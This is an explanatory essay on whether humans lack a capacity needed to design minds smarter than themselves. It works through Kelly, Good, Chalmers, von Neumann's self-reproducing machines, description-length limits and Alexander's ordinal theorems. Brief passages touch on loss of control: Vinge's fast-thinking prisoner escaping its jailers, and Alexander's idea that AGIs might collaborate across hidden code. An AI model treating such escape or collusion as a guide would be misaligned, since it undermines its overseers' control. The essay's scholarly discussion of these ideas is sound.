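# Whether humans lack a mental capacity needed to design minds more intelligent than their own

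## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

Humans have built machines that outperform them at many tasks, and many people expect them to build machines that are better at thinking in general. This assumes that the human mind has every capacity needed to design a mind more intelligent than itself. Other animals do not seem to have what this takes. Nobody expects a chimpanzee to design a mind better than a chimpanzee's, and it is hard to see how a chimpanzee could find out what it lacks. Humans, though more intelligent, might also lack a capacity they need and be unable to find out what it is.

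The American writer Kevin Kelly set out this doubt in *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an undated essay on his blog, The Technium. By "up-creation" he means making something that exceeds its maker. A frog has some intelligence, he writes, but not enough to invent software that could steer a frog-like head to catch flies, let alone play chess. He is a little less sure about chimpanzees. Humans assume they can do it, but Kelly suspects they are confusing the ability to vaguely picture a mind greater than their own with the ability to build one. The human mind may lack "some special intellectual ingredient", in which case humans would be hardly better at up-creation than chimpanzees and would differ mainly in being able to imagine a level they cannot reach.

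A special ingredient, in the strict sense, is a mental capacity without which a mind cannot produce one more intelligent than itself, however much time, help or equipment it has. So a mind that fails only because it lacks time or teachers is not missing a special ingredient.

Kelly also considers a rival hypothesis, that human minds may have crossed a "universal threshold" and can make the next more intelligent mind, which can make the next, and so on until every possible mind is within reach. He calls this an act of faith. He accepts that greater things can come from lesser ones, as people evolved from single cells, but he denies this shows that everything can come from people. He also thought artificial intelligence had a bleak record, with the chess computer Deep Blue as its only promising result, but later machines have made that judgement out of date.

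### The premise in Good's argument

The best-known argument for machines far beyond human intelligence assumes what Kelly doubts, that humans can design a mind more intelligent than their own. The British statistician I. J. Good gave it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in a passage that Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) later quoted at length. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

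Good's argument starts with the first ultraintelligent machine and moves on to its successors, so it gives no reason to think that people can make the first. Good knew that this was a separate matter, since people would have to understand more about the brain, or about thought, before they could design it.

Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had explained why he was hopeful. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms existed for only about a million of them. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine baby would then cost many times more than the lizard, but a machine baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary machine baby. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it for a better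 design.

This is suggestive at most, because it measures distance by how long evolution took, and an engineer might still need a long time for a step that evolution made quickly. Good himself allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", though he would have bet against it. He added that the ceiling might hold until artificially bred human geniuses worked on the problem, which implies that present-day humans could be just below the required level.

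In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, objected to the argument that human intelligence is a special point because only humans are clever enough to design new intelligence. He replied that this "supposes its conclusion", because people may or may not be clever enough to start the process. He also asked whether the human level that matters is that of the average person or the smartest person who ever lived. Walsh still expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years. He seems to be right that the argument does not establish its conclusion, though its unargued premise could still be true.

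The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He split Good's reasoning into steps: people will make machines of human level, they will extend the method to get beyond that level, and those machines will go much further. He used "failure of takeoff" to mean that more intelligent minds could exist but humans cannot make them. He thought this unlikely. Evolution reached human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, ought to be able to do it faster. And once a method such as machine learning has reached human level, somebody will probably improve it. It would be odd if the limit on what humans can make fell exactly at the human level.

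That last consideration counts only against someone who already accepts that people can design minds as intelligent as their own. A limit well below human level would be no coincidence. Chimpanzees, for example, presumably can't design minds anywhere near as intelligent as their own.

### Three hypotheses

Chalmers also supplied notation that makes the disagreement easier to state. Let G(x) be how much of a given mental ability a mind x has, and let G′(x) be the most of that ability that x can give to a mind it creates. The question is whether G′(x) is greater than G(x) for humans. A threshold is a level of ability below which a mind can create only lesser minds, so that G′(x) is smaller than G(x), and above which it can create greater ones.

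There may be no threshold, for either of two opposite reasons. Perhaps no mind can make a greater one, because a maker must always exceed what it makes. A single clear counterexample would refute this. Or perhaps success depends on method, time and equipment, and hardly at all on the maker's intelligence. On this second view, even a maker with no intelligence could succeed with the right process, as evolution did, and chimpanzees fail because they lack such a process, not because they lack intelligence. Machines should then improve as people put more resources into them, with no special change at the human level.

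If there is a threshold and humans are above it, humans should eventually succeed, while no amount of help would let chimpanzees do the same. Kelly's optimistic version adds that all possible minds then come within reach. Chalmers's analysis shows how much support that further claim needs. He calls an ability self-amplifying if the maker can create a mind that exceeds it in that ability, and if, for later makers, any proportional gain in their own level of the ability (G) brings at least as large a proportional gain in the level they can create (G′). The ratio of G′ to G then never falls as G rises. So if humans can make a mind 10 percent better than themselves, that mind can make one at least 10 percent better than itself, and 49 such generations give a hundredfold increase. But if the gains halve each time, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the series levels off about 21 percent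 above the human starting point. Humans would then be above the threshold, but most greater minds would still be out of reach.

Kelly made a similar comparison in another undated essay, *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*. He imagined a ladder with unevenly spaced rungs, where a mind might make one smarter than itself, but the new mind would get stuck at the next gap. He then preferred a landscape of hills, because he thinks intelligence grows in many directions at once. A mind near the top of one hill may be excellent at its own kind of thinking but have no way to reach a higher hill.

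Or there may be a threshold with humans below it. People would then keep making machines that beat them at particular tasks, but the machines' general ability would stall at or below the human level, however much anyone spent. Failure so far can never distinguish this hypothesis from slow success, because the early record would look the same if humans were above the threshold but the job was hard. An undisputed success would refute it. Kelly is confident that humans can at least imagine or identify a greater mind, so there is some hope that people would recognize a success.

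### The terms that decide the answer

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "intelligent". One mind can be more intelligent than another in one domain, meaning it is better at reaching goals or solving problems of one sort, or more intelligent in general, meaning it is better across nearly all domains. A mind is often better in one domain without being better in general. Kelly (2017) points out that squirrels can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years. The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, lists among Kelly's claims that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, because intelligence has more than one dimension. If that were right, his question about up-creation would have no answer in its general form.

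Requiring an exact scale of intelligence seems too strong. Chalmers avoids it by dropping the word "intelligence", picking an ability such as programming, and asking whether people can make something better at it than they are. Another way is to compare minds by how wide a range of problems they can handle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated this with coin flips in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). One predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is perfect for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession, having seen M heads and N tails, gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), and so learns the bias of any coin. If the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule only settles on one third for heads, whereas a person sees the pattern and predicts each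 flip. Each predictor in this series can handle more kinds of sequence than the one before, and we can tell this without an exact scale of intelligence.

Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind better in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind running at high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence. The distinction affects what counts as success, because people might one day copy a brain into a faster medium without knowing how to improve it. Speed still matters in practice, though. Vinge thought that a prisoner who could think a million times faster than the jailers would find a way out.

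The answer may also depend on whether the maker is one person or a whole civilisation. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, wrote in an essay quoted by Mind Matters (2018) that none of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence greater than itself. But he thought that civilisation as a whole would do it, with its books, computers and mathematics. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang takes a related view in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). He notes that people with an IQ of 160 have not been able to raise someone else's from 70 to 100, so being intelligent is not enough to be able to create intelligence. In a passage reproduced by the Brain Networks Laboratory (2021), he argues that people today are no more intelligent than their ancestors but have more cognitive tools, such as double-entry bookkeeping, and use them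 to invent more powerful ones.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet by spelling out the claim: brains of a certain size and design can solve some problem only in groups of a certain number, over a certain time, with certain aids. This implies nothing about what a different sort of brain would need. The same formula helps with Kelly's comparison, which is lopsided because he compares the human mind "collectively" with the mind of a single chimpanzee. In these terms, a special ingredient is something that no number of helpers, amount of time or supply of aids could replace.

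The last distinction is between design by understanding and design by search. Design by understanding means working out how each part of a thing will contribute to what it does. Design by search means generating variants and keeping those that score better, without knowing why they work. Evolution and the training of neural networks are both examples of search. A human searcher needs a checkable signal, which is a test of success that the searcher can apply without being able to succeed at the task, such as whether a game ended in a win. Good's 1965 paper called for better understanding, but in 1962 he had already foreseen machines whose designers would not fully understand the logic behind their decisions. Kelly came to the same possibility in conversation with the historian George Dyson, and added to his list of minds one that cannot design a greater mind but can set up the conditions for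 one to emerge. Such a mind would lack the ability to design by understanding, but not a special ingredient, since it would still produce the greater mind.

### A calculator and a child

Whether Kelly's example of the pocket calculator counts as a success depends on these choices. He says it is thousands of times better at arithmetic than the schoolchildren who use it. If being more intelligent in one domain is enough, people succeeded long ago and lack no necessary capacity. If the standard is nearly all domains, the calculator is not evidence either way. Someone who requires a mind better in kind may not count it even in arithmetic, because a patient person could follow the same procedures on paper. Its designers understood those procedures, so it also provides no evidence about search.

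A child who surpasses a parent does not count as a mind the parent designed, even though the child may be ahead in almost everything. The parents did not work out how to produce a more intelligent child, or try many variants and keep the best. They relied on a process they had inherited. Chalmers notes that reproduction is the standard way of making human-level intelligence and that people have no easy way of improving it. A simpler reason to exclude births is that some chimpanzees, and some frogs, are presumably brighter than their mothers. If births counted, even frogs would pass the test, and there would be no puzzle to explain.

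The question worth arguing about is whether humanity, with its tools and accumulated knowledge, can produce a mind that is better than any human's in nearly all domains, and in more than speed. It could do so either by understanding or by search. The fair comparison for humanity is a whole population of chimpanzees, given as much time and help as they can use.

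## Must a maker be at least as complex as what it makes?

Perhaps nothing can make a thing greater than itself. If so, humans would not be missing a particular capacity, because no mind could do what Kelly doubts that humans can do. The mathematician John von Neumann explained why this idea is tempting in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena in September 1948. Suppose that an automaton A (a machine that runs by itself according to fixed rules) can build another automaton, B. A must in some way have contained a complete description of B, along with whatever reads the description and carries out the building. A therefore seems to hold everything that B does and more, so complexity should fall every time one machine makes another.

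Von Neumann did not accept this, because organisms produce offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods of evolution simple ancestors have had far more complex descendants. He returned to the problem in lectures of December 1949, which Arthur Burks later edited for von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He remarked that it seems obvious that complexity must fall when one thinks of machine tools, which are more complicated than the parts they make, but the opposite seems obvious when one thinks of animals. He thought that too little was known about organisms to settle the matter, so he set out to specify completely, on paper, an artificial machine that makes another as complex as itself.

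### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The main idea came from the English mathematician Alan Turing. In the 1930s he defined a computing machine as a box with a finite number of internal states and a long paper tape. At each step the box reads one square of the tape. The mark there and the current state determine what the box writes, which way it moves the tape and which state it enters next, so a finite table can describe any such machine completely. Turing proved that one of these machines, the universal machine, can read the table of any other and, with enough time and tape, imitate it, even if the other is twice as large and complex. Von Neumann thought this no more mysterious than the ability to follow a dictionary and a grammar.

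Turing's machines only write on tape, but von Neumann wanted machines that build machines. He imagined one floating in a reservoir with a practically unlimited supply of simple parts, of about a dozen kinds. Burks, working from other people's notes on lectures given in June 1948, lists eight kinds: four that handle signals, a rigid rod, an organ that welds parts together, one that cuts them apart, and a muscle that contracts when stimulated. The instructions are themselves chains of rods, in which a side rod stands for 1 and a missing side rod for 0.

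The machine has these components:

- A, the constructor, takes an instruction that describes any machine, collects the parts and builds that machine.
- B, the copier, makes a copy of any instruction without interpreting it.
- C, the control, first has A build the machine that the instruction describes. It then has B copy the instruction, puts the copy inside the new machine and sets the new machine loose.

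Von Neumann used D for the combination of A, B and C. Machine E is D with an instruction inside it, I(D), that describes D. When E runs, A builds a new D, B copies I(D), and C puts the copy inside the new D. This produces a second E, and both machines can repeat the process.

Von Neumann avoided an infinite regress by having the instruction I(D) describe only D. If the machine had to contain a full description of itself, it would also need a description of that description, and so on. Instead, the machine uses I(D) twice, first when A follows it as orders and again when B copies it. The order of construction is not circular either, since D is complete before anybody writes I(D). Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene before biologists discovered the structure of DNA in 1953, though he warned that a natural gene probably contains only cues and no complete description.

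He then added another automaton, F, which can be of any kind. If the instruction describes D and F together, the machine makes an F each time it reproduces. Accidental damage to the description of D will usually leave offspring that cannot reproduce. But if an accident changes only the description of F, so that it now describes F′, the offspring still reproduce and make F′ instead. Their descendants all do the same, because B copies the altered instruction just as it copied the original. F′ may well be more complex than F.

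The extra complexity comes from the instruction. A can build things much larger than itself, and von Neumann said this should puzzle nobody, because a larger product needs a larger instruction. In the 1949 lectures he conceded that A and B on their own don't refute the intuition that a product must always be simpler than its maker. A builds a machine only from a complete description, which on any reasonable view is as complex as the machine. B copies descriptions, and two copies are no more advanced than one. E does refute the intuition, but for a product to be more complex than its maker, something has to improve the instruction.

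Von Neumann's construction shows that a maker can produce something more complex than itself, but it doesn't show how to write the better instructions, which is the whole difficulty in designing a better mind. Evolution finds better instructions by search. Random mutations change the instructions, and the versions that work survive. Nothing in this process contains a description of the eventual result at any point.

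The artificial-life researcher Barry McMullin reads von Neumann as having cared mainly about this growth of complexity, with self-reproduction as a means to it. On his reading, the important fact is that the same constructor can follow a vast range of instructions, so small changes to the instructions can lead from simple machines to complex ones without anybody redesigning the constructor. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, likewise divide von Neumann's problem in two. Von Neumann explicitly solved how a mechanism can make its equal, but he showed only in principle how complexity could rise over many generations, and his own machine had no source of variation. Artificial systems that reproduce, vary and undergo natural selection arrived in the 1990s, with Thomas Ray's Tierra and Sayama's evoloops.

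### The critical size

Von Neumann concluded from his construction that automata below a certain level of complexity can produce only simpler automata, while those above it can reproduce themselves "or even construct higher entities". In 1949 he called this level a critical size and said that above it construction could become "explosive", with each machine making others more complex than itself. He said he had no good estimate of the critical size, but guessed that it would be "in the millions" of parts for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part.

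This sounds much like the threshold in Kelly's optimistic hypothesis, but it may be a threshold in something other than intelligence. Von Neumann said that by "complication" he meant "the potentiality to do things", so an object is highly complex if it can do very difficult things, which is close to ability. But when he came to the critical size, he measured complication by counting parts, which he called the crudest possible standard. The machine E shows that something can make another thing with as many parts as it has, but this gives no reason to think that the ability to solve problems behaves in the same way.

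He also did not prove that everything below the critical size degenerates. His construction sets only an upper limit, since it shows that a machine as large as E can make its equal, and some smaller things can too. Sayama and Nehaniv mention crystals, and also a grid of cells in which each cell's new state is the sum of its neighbours' states, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number. Every finite pattern on such a grid gets copied, however simple it is, because the grid's rule produces the copies rather than anything in the pattern. In 1984 Christopher Langton made loops on a grid that, like E, copy themselves by carrying out and copying an instruction, but these loops cannot pass on a change. So there is probably no single critical size, because the size needed depends on what the surroundings provide and on whether the copies must be able to inherit improvements.

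### Description length

One kind of complexity has an exact measure, called description length or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a million 1s has a small description length because a short program can print it, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The exact figure depends on the programming language, but switching from one language to another changes it by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object.

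With this measure, von Neumann's intuition becomes a theorem. Write K for description length, and suppose that a program p, when given an input x, produces an output y. Then

K(y) ≤ K(p) + K(x) + c,

where c is a constant. The proof is short. Take the shortest program that produces p and the shortest that produces x, and add a few fixed instructions for running p on x. The combined program produces y, so the shortest program for y cannot be longer than this one. The constant c is the length of the added instructions.

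If we treat a maker as a program, anything it makes has a description no longer than the combined description of the maker and everything it takes in, plus a constant. This limit on description length does not imply a similar limit on the maker's ability.

The limit applies to the maker and its input together, and random input easily adds description length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard counting argument that there are too few short programs for most long strings to have one. For 1,000 coin tosses, the chance that any program of 980 bits or fewer prints the result is at most about one in a million. A chimpanzee that kept tossing coins and left them in a row as they landed would eventually produce something with a greater description length than its own brain but no intelligence.

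Ability can also increase without any increase in description length. For example, someone who often loses at noughts and crosses can write a program that never loses. A few lines of code are enough to score a position for the player whose turn it is. If the opponent already has three in a row, the score is −1. If not, and the board is full, the score is 0. Otherwise, the program tries every legal move, scores each resulting position in the same way from the opponent's side, reverses the signs, and keeps the highest score. It then plays a move that gets that score.

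The rule applies itself again after each trial move, so the program examines every way the game could continue. From an empty board there are 255,168 possible games, counting the same moves in a different order as a different game. After working through them all, the program scores the empty board as 0, which means that neither side can force a win. From then on it always has a move that keeps its score at 0 or better, and no reply can lower that score, so it cannot lose.

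Suppose this program's author plays second against a good opponent, who opens in the top left corner. The author replies in the middle of the top row. The opponent takes the centre, and the author has to block in the bottom right corner. The opponent then takes the bottom left corner, threatening to complete both the left column and a diagonal, and the author can block only one. The program would never make that first reply, because its search includes this continuation, which its author may never have noticed. To write the program, the author had to know the rules and see that trying everything would work, but did not have to know any good moves.

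All of this is consistent with the inequality, because the program has a far smaller description length than its author even though it plays better. A complete table of its moves would cover thousands of positions, but its description length would also be small, since the short program generates it. The program adds the work of finding out what the rules imply, which description length doesn't measure because it doesn't include running time. Turing described the underlying mistake in 1950, writing that people tend to assume a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it is presented with that fact.

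One small game is enough to refute the claim that no product can surpass its maker in a single domain, even if the program, like the pocket calculator, is only faster and more patient than its author. The author could work through all the games by hand in about a month without sleep, at ten seconds a game. A stricter rule for general ability would need a separate argument, because the inequality doesn't distinguish general ability from skill at one game.

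Chess has far too many possible games to search exhaustively. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, which does not depend on such a search and learned to play at a superhuman level from only the rules and its own practice games. The rules and the learning method are both simple to describe, so by the classical measures the trained program contains little information. Finzi and colleagues think this is "clearly missing the mark". They propose a different measure, epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity, even when it follows fixed rules and takes in no new data. Epiplexity may or may not be the right measure, but they are right that description length omits most of what people want to know about a player's skill.

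### Attempts to make the threshold exact

Von Neumann never defined complexity or degeneration precisely, and he never calculated his threshold. Menezes and Kabamba (2008), in *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems*, report that nobody published a value in the next 60 years. They cared about the threshold because they wanted to find the smallest set of robots and supplies that could start a self-reproducing colony in space, since each kilogram of payload requires another eighty kilograms at launch.

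*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, a 2008 conference paper, introduced a theory of "generation rank", the number of further generations that a machine can start. A machine has rank 0 if it cannot make another machine, whatever resources it uses. It has rank 1 if it can make a machine, but only one of rank 0, rank 2 if the best it can make is a machine of rank 1, and so on. It has full rank if it can start a line that never has to end. The theorem is that a machine below full rank can make only machines of lower rank than its own. If a machine of rank 2 could make another of rank 2, for example, its own rank would have been at least 3. A machine with full rank can avoid this decline.

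Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, derived from this the minimum information needed to specify a machine whose descendants do not degenerate. They then simulated a robot arm that assembles another arm from its components. Small placement errors grew with each generation until reproduction failed. When they gave the arm sensors and let it correct its errors, the decline stopped, as expected from the calculated thresholds.

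This threshold is real and proven, but it measures only how long a line of descent can last. A bacterium has full rank, and the chess computer Deep Blue has rank 0. A machine could have full rank and never make anything better than itself. If human minds could make only equals, they would also have full rank, and Kelly's doubt about them would still be correct.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a threshold for sustained self-improvement, which requires that a system have access to a description of itself and be able to simulate its own operation. They start from the logician Stephen Kleene's theorem that, for every computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. A program can therefore work with its own complete code, by much the same method that von Neumann used for E.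 Zhang and colleagues build a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, scores the outcome and writes a modified version, which then runs and repeats the process.

They prove that a finite series of self-modifications can turn a program of this kind into any program, and that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modification is an improvement. They also prove that a finite system that can compute and carry out any change to itself, without being given its own code from outside, must contain a description of its working part and something that reads the description.

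These results are weaker than they may sound. Zhang and colleagues show that every program is within reach by using a system that accepts every change and counts through all possible texts until it arrives at the one required. It reaches better programs, but also all the worse ones, and nothing guides it towards the better. A stored description is required only if a built-in ability to read one's own code counts as outside help. Von Neumann also considered machines that reproduce by examining their own bodies, which Sayama and Nehaniv count as a second solution to his problem, with no separate description at any stage.

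Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can sustain repeated self-modification only if it starts with the structure they describe, and more informally that systems with too little knowledge of themselves will stall or get worse. They have not shown that such a threshold exists in actual language models, and they say that even a system with the right structure may not improve. They also class blind mutation with the degenerative processes below the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with their own account of von Neumann, in which mutation and inheritance produce more sophisticated machines.

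Their conjecture and the related theorems about minds that know their successor's code are about systems that rewrite themselves. People who build a separate mind, by contrast, need a description of that mind, or a search that will find one, and it is not obvious that they also need a description of their own brains. If the conjecture is true, it may limit what a machine can do for itself after people have built it, but it does not identify anything that people lack.

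### Turing's critical mass

Turing had suggested another kind of threshold in 1950, in reply to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He compared minds to atomic piles, the old name for nuclear reactors. If a pile is below its critical size, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that soon dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that they produce on average less than one idea in response to each idea they are given. He thought a small proportion are supercritical and may respond to one idea with a whole theory. He considered animal minds definitely subcritical, and asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

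Such a threshold could be sharp. Suppose that each idea leads on average to r more. If r is less than 1, a single idea leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − r) ideas, counting itself, which is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once r reaches 1, the expected total has no limit. A slight increase in r can therefore separate a mind whose thoughts soon run out from one that can go on indefinitely, even though both have the same capacities.

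If human and chimpanzee minds differ in this way, chimpanzees may fail at Kelly's task without lacking any one mental component that humans have. The comparison also allows for minds that reach the threshold only in a group, if ideas that would lead to no others in one mind prompt new ones in another. But Turing offered no way to count ideas, and a mind that produces ideas endlessly may still never produce the ones needed to design a better mind. He said himself that he did not mean the comparison as a convincing argument.

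## Can it be proved that no mind can design a better one?

Unlike the limits on description length and on lines of descent, the limit proved by the mathematician Samuel Alexander (2019) in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* concerns ability, at least in mathematics. Under his assumptions, a machine that designs another machine on its own always ranks above its creation on a scale of mathematical knowledge. This limit applies to every maker, however capable, whereas von Neumann's threshold does not.

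### Measuring a mind with ordinals

The scale consists of ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, later by ω·2, and much later by ω·ω. The ordinals go up without end, but any sequence of steps down through them is finite. For example, the first step down from ω must land on a finite number, perhaps a million, which leaves at most a million more steps.

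Alexander represents ordinals with computer programs that print other programs. A program counts as an ordinal notation if everything it prints is itself an ordinal notation. The definition avoids circularity by starting from `End`, a program that stops at once and qualifies because it prints nothing. He takes the smallest collection of programs that fits the rule, which excludes programs such as one that prints its own code. The ordinal of a notation is the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it prints.

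| Program | What it prints | Its ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| `End` | nothing | 0 |
| `Print('End')` | `End` | 1 |
| `Print('Print('End')')` | `Print('End')` | 2 |
| a loop that keeps adding `Print` | all the programs above, and every later one in the series | ω |
| a program that prints the loop | the loop | ω + 1 |

The loop starts with the text `End` and prints it. It then repeatedly wraps the text in a `Print` command and prints the result, forever. Its outputs have the ordinals 0, 1, 2 and so on, so its own ordinal is ω. A second loop that starts from the first loop's text instead of `End` reaches ω·2. A third can start from the second loop's text, and anyone who notices the pattern can write a single program that prints the whole series of loops and reaches ω·ω.

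Each jump requires noticing a pattern and finding a way to put all of it into one program. Alexander conjectures that every new jump takes more intelligence than the ones before, which is why he thinks the ordinals can measure intelligence. No program can print all the notations and nothing else. Such a program would itself be a notation, so it would have to print itself, and its ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

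To score a mind, he imagines cutting it off from all outside stimulus and ordering it to spend eternity stating the facts it knows. The mind must be truthful, meaning that everything it knows is true, and mechanical, meaning that some computer program could produce the same list of facts. Its score is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it knows to be notations. A mind that recognised only `End`, `Print('End')` and the rest of that series would score ω. One that also recognised the loop could wrap it in `Print` commands, and would score at least ω·2.

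Alexander acknowledges that this test is narrow. He compares it to an IQ score, which psychologists find useful even though one number can't capture everything about a mind.

### The two theorems

Suppose that a truthful machine X makes a truthful machine Y, and that X knows Y's code and also knows that Y is truthful. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, gives an informal version of the proof that X must score higher than Y. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can attempt nearly any task.) It goes as follows:

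1. X uses Y's code to write a program P, which prints every notation that Y would ever name.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints really is a notation.
3. It follows that P is a notation too, and X knows this.
4. P's ordinal is the smallest one greater than those of all the notations Y knows. By definition, that is Y's score.
5. X's score is greater than the ordinal of every notation X knows, and P is one of these. So X scores higher than Y.

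For example, if Y recognised only the series that begins with `End`, P would print the same things as the loop, and X would get past ω.

X never has to run Y's code, so it doesn't matter if simulating Y would take far more computing power than X has. X can write a general program that simulates any machine from its code, and paste in Y's code as text. The proof also applies if X chooses Y at random from several designs. If X knows that the result will be truthful whichever design comes up, X must know that each design is truthful, so the proof applies to each.

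Suppose that X makes Y, Y makes Z, and so on, and that each machine knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful. The scores are ordinals that fall at every step, and every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so the series of machines must end. This second theorem should interest even people who think the scores have nothing to do with intelligence, because the scores do not appear in its conclusion. Alexander compares it with the Knight-Darwin Law, Darwin's principle that no line of organisms can fertilise itself for ever without an occasional cross with another individual.

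In his 2019 paper he wrote that Good's intelligence explosion is "not a foregone conclusion", and also that his own second theorem seems to disprove it or at least limit it severely. The milder claim is easier to defend, because the theorems depend on premises that real makers of AI don't satisfy.

### Where real makers differ

The premise that makers know the code is roughly correct, since the developers of a language model have its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Alexander says that the logician Kurt Gödel anticipated his argument in 1951, when he remarked that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures", since they have only the properties he gave them. Gödel was discussing whether people invent mathematics. Applied to machines, his remark is false even of simple ones. Someone who writes a program to calculate the digits of π has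 fixed every digit it will print, but may have to run it to learn the thousandth. Developers know much less about what a trained model will do. They choose the data and the training method, but training sets the weights, and they have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

Truthfulness is a bigger problem, because the second step of the proof requires the maker to know that its machine is truthful. Language models sometimes assert falsehoods, and nobody has proved that any of them is truthful even about mathematics. Alexander argues that a maker who wants a highly intelligent machine should design it not to believe mathematical falsehoods. That seems right, but a maker can do this without knowing that it has succeeded.

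He also assumes that a mind knows everything that follows from what it knows. Logicians often assume this to keep their theories manageable, and Alexander defends it only for idealised minds. Here the assumption rules out one of the main ways a creation can surpass its maker. Under it, whoever wrote the noughts-and-crosses program would already have known how never to lose.

This can produce absurd scores. Suppose a developer knows that a theorem-proving program is truthful, but could never have found any of its proofs. The developer can write a few lines of code that print every notation the prover will ever name, and so score higher than the prover, even though most people would say the prover was better at mathematics.

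Alexander accepts that Y might be much faster than X and better at solving problems in real time. He suggests that a line of machines could seem to improve for many generations while its mathematical knowledge declined. He compares this to a mathematical game in which a hydra grows new heads whenever the player cuts one off, yet always dies in the end. But a machine that kept solving problems its makers couldn't solve would pass any ordinary test of being more intelligent in those domains, even if its ordinal score was low.

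Y could also learn things after X had built it. To deal with this, Alexander tells X everything Y has observed, and only then compares the two. This is fair if the aim is to test what X could deduce, but it means accepting that Y may come to know more than a maker who hasn't had the same experience.

Alexander himself points out another exception. Suppose that two machines, S and T, each write part of a third machine, U, and keep their code secret from each other. If they trust each other, they can both trust U, but neither knows all of U's code, so the proof doesn't apply and U may score higher than both. But if S and T descend from a single ancestor that could work out U's code and truthfulness from theirs, U must score lower than that ancestor. Alexander infers that AGIs may need to collaborate to keep reproducing, and that people who worry about losing control could limit how many different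 AGIs they build.

It would be strange if two makers could build a better mind only by hiding things from each other. If S and T later exchanged their code, their scores would rise above U's, even though U would work exactly as before. In general, the theorem does not limit what X can build. X always ranks above Y because X's score includes everything that follows from having Y's code and knowing that Y is truthful.

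### A limit on trust

A machine that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, which has the same score. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the machine cannot know that the copy is truthful. If it knew this, it would also know that it was truthful itself, and the logician William Reinhardt showed in 1985 that an idealised machine cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

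A truthful machine that knows its own code can make a copy that outranks it by adding one assumption. Call the machine X, and let P be a program that prints every notation X will ever name. P is itself a notation because X is truthful, but X cannot know this, because P's ordinal equals X's own score. X can still copy its own code and add the assumption that P is a notation. The assumption is true, so the copy is still truthful, and it scores higher than X. The copy can then do the same, and so can every machine after it, without end. The gain is too trivial to count as designing a better mind. But X, working alone and knowing all of the code, still makes something that outranks it on Alexander's scale, lacking only a proof that the extra assumption is true.

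Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff describe a closely related problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action serves its goal, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. The agent can't foresee everything the successor will do. It knows only that the successor will prove that each action serves the goal before taking it. To approve the successor, the agent therefore needs to prove that whatever this proof system proves is true.

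The Löbian obstacle, which follows from a theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955, makes this impossible. Under the theorem, if a proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, it can already prove S. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove in general that its own proofs are sound, and the agent can't approve its successor.

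The agent can approve a successor whose proof system is weaker than its own, but that successor can approve only one with a still weaker system, and so on, much as the scores fall in Alexander's chain. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but regarded the underlying problem as only partly solved. Alexander mentions that logicians have constructed endless descending chains of theories. He says these don't contradict his second theorem because they work only in languages weaker than the ones he has in mind.

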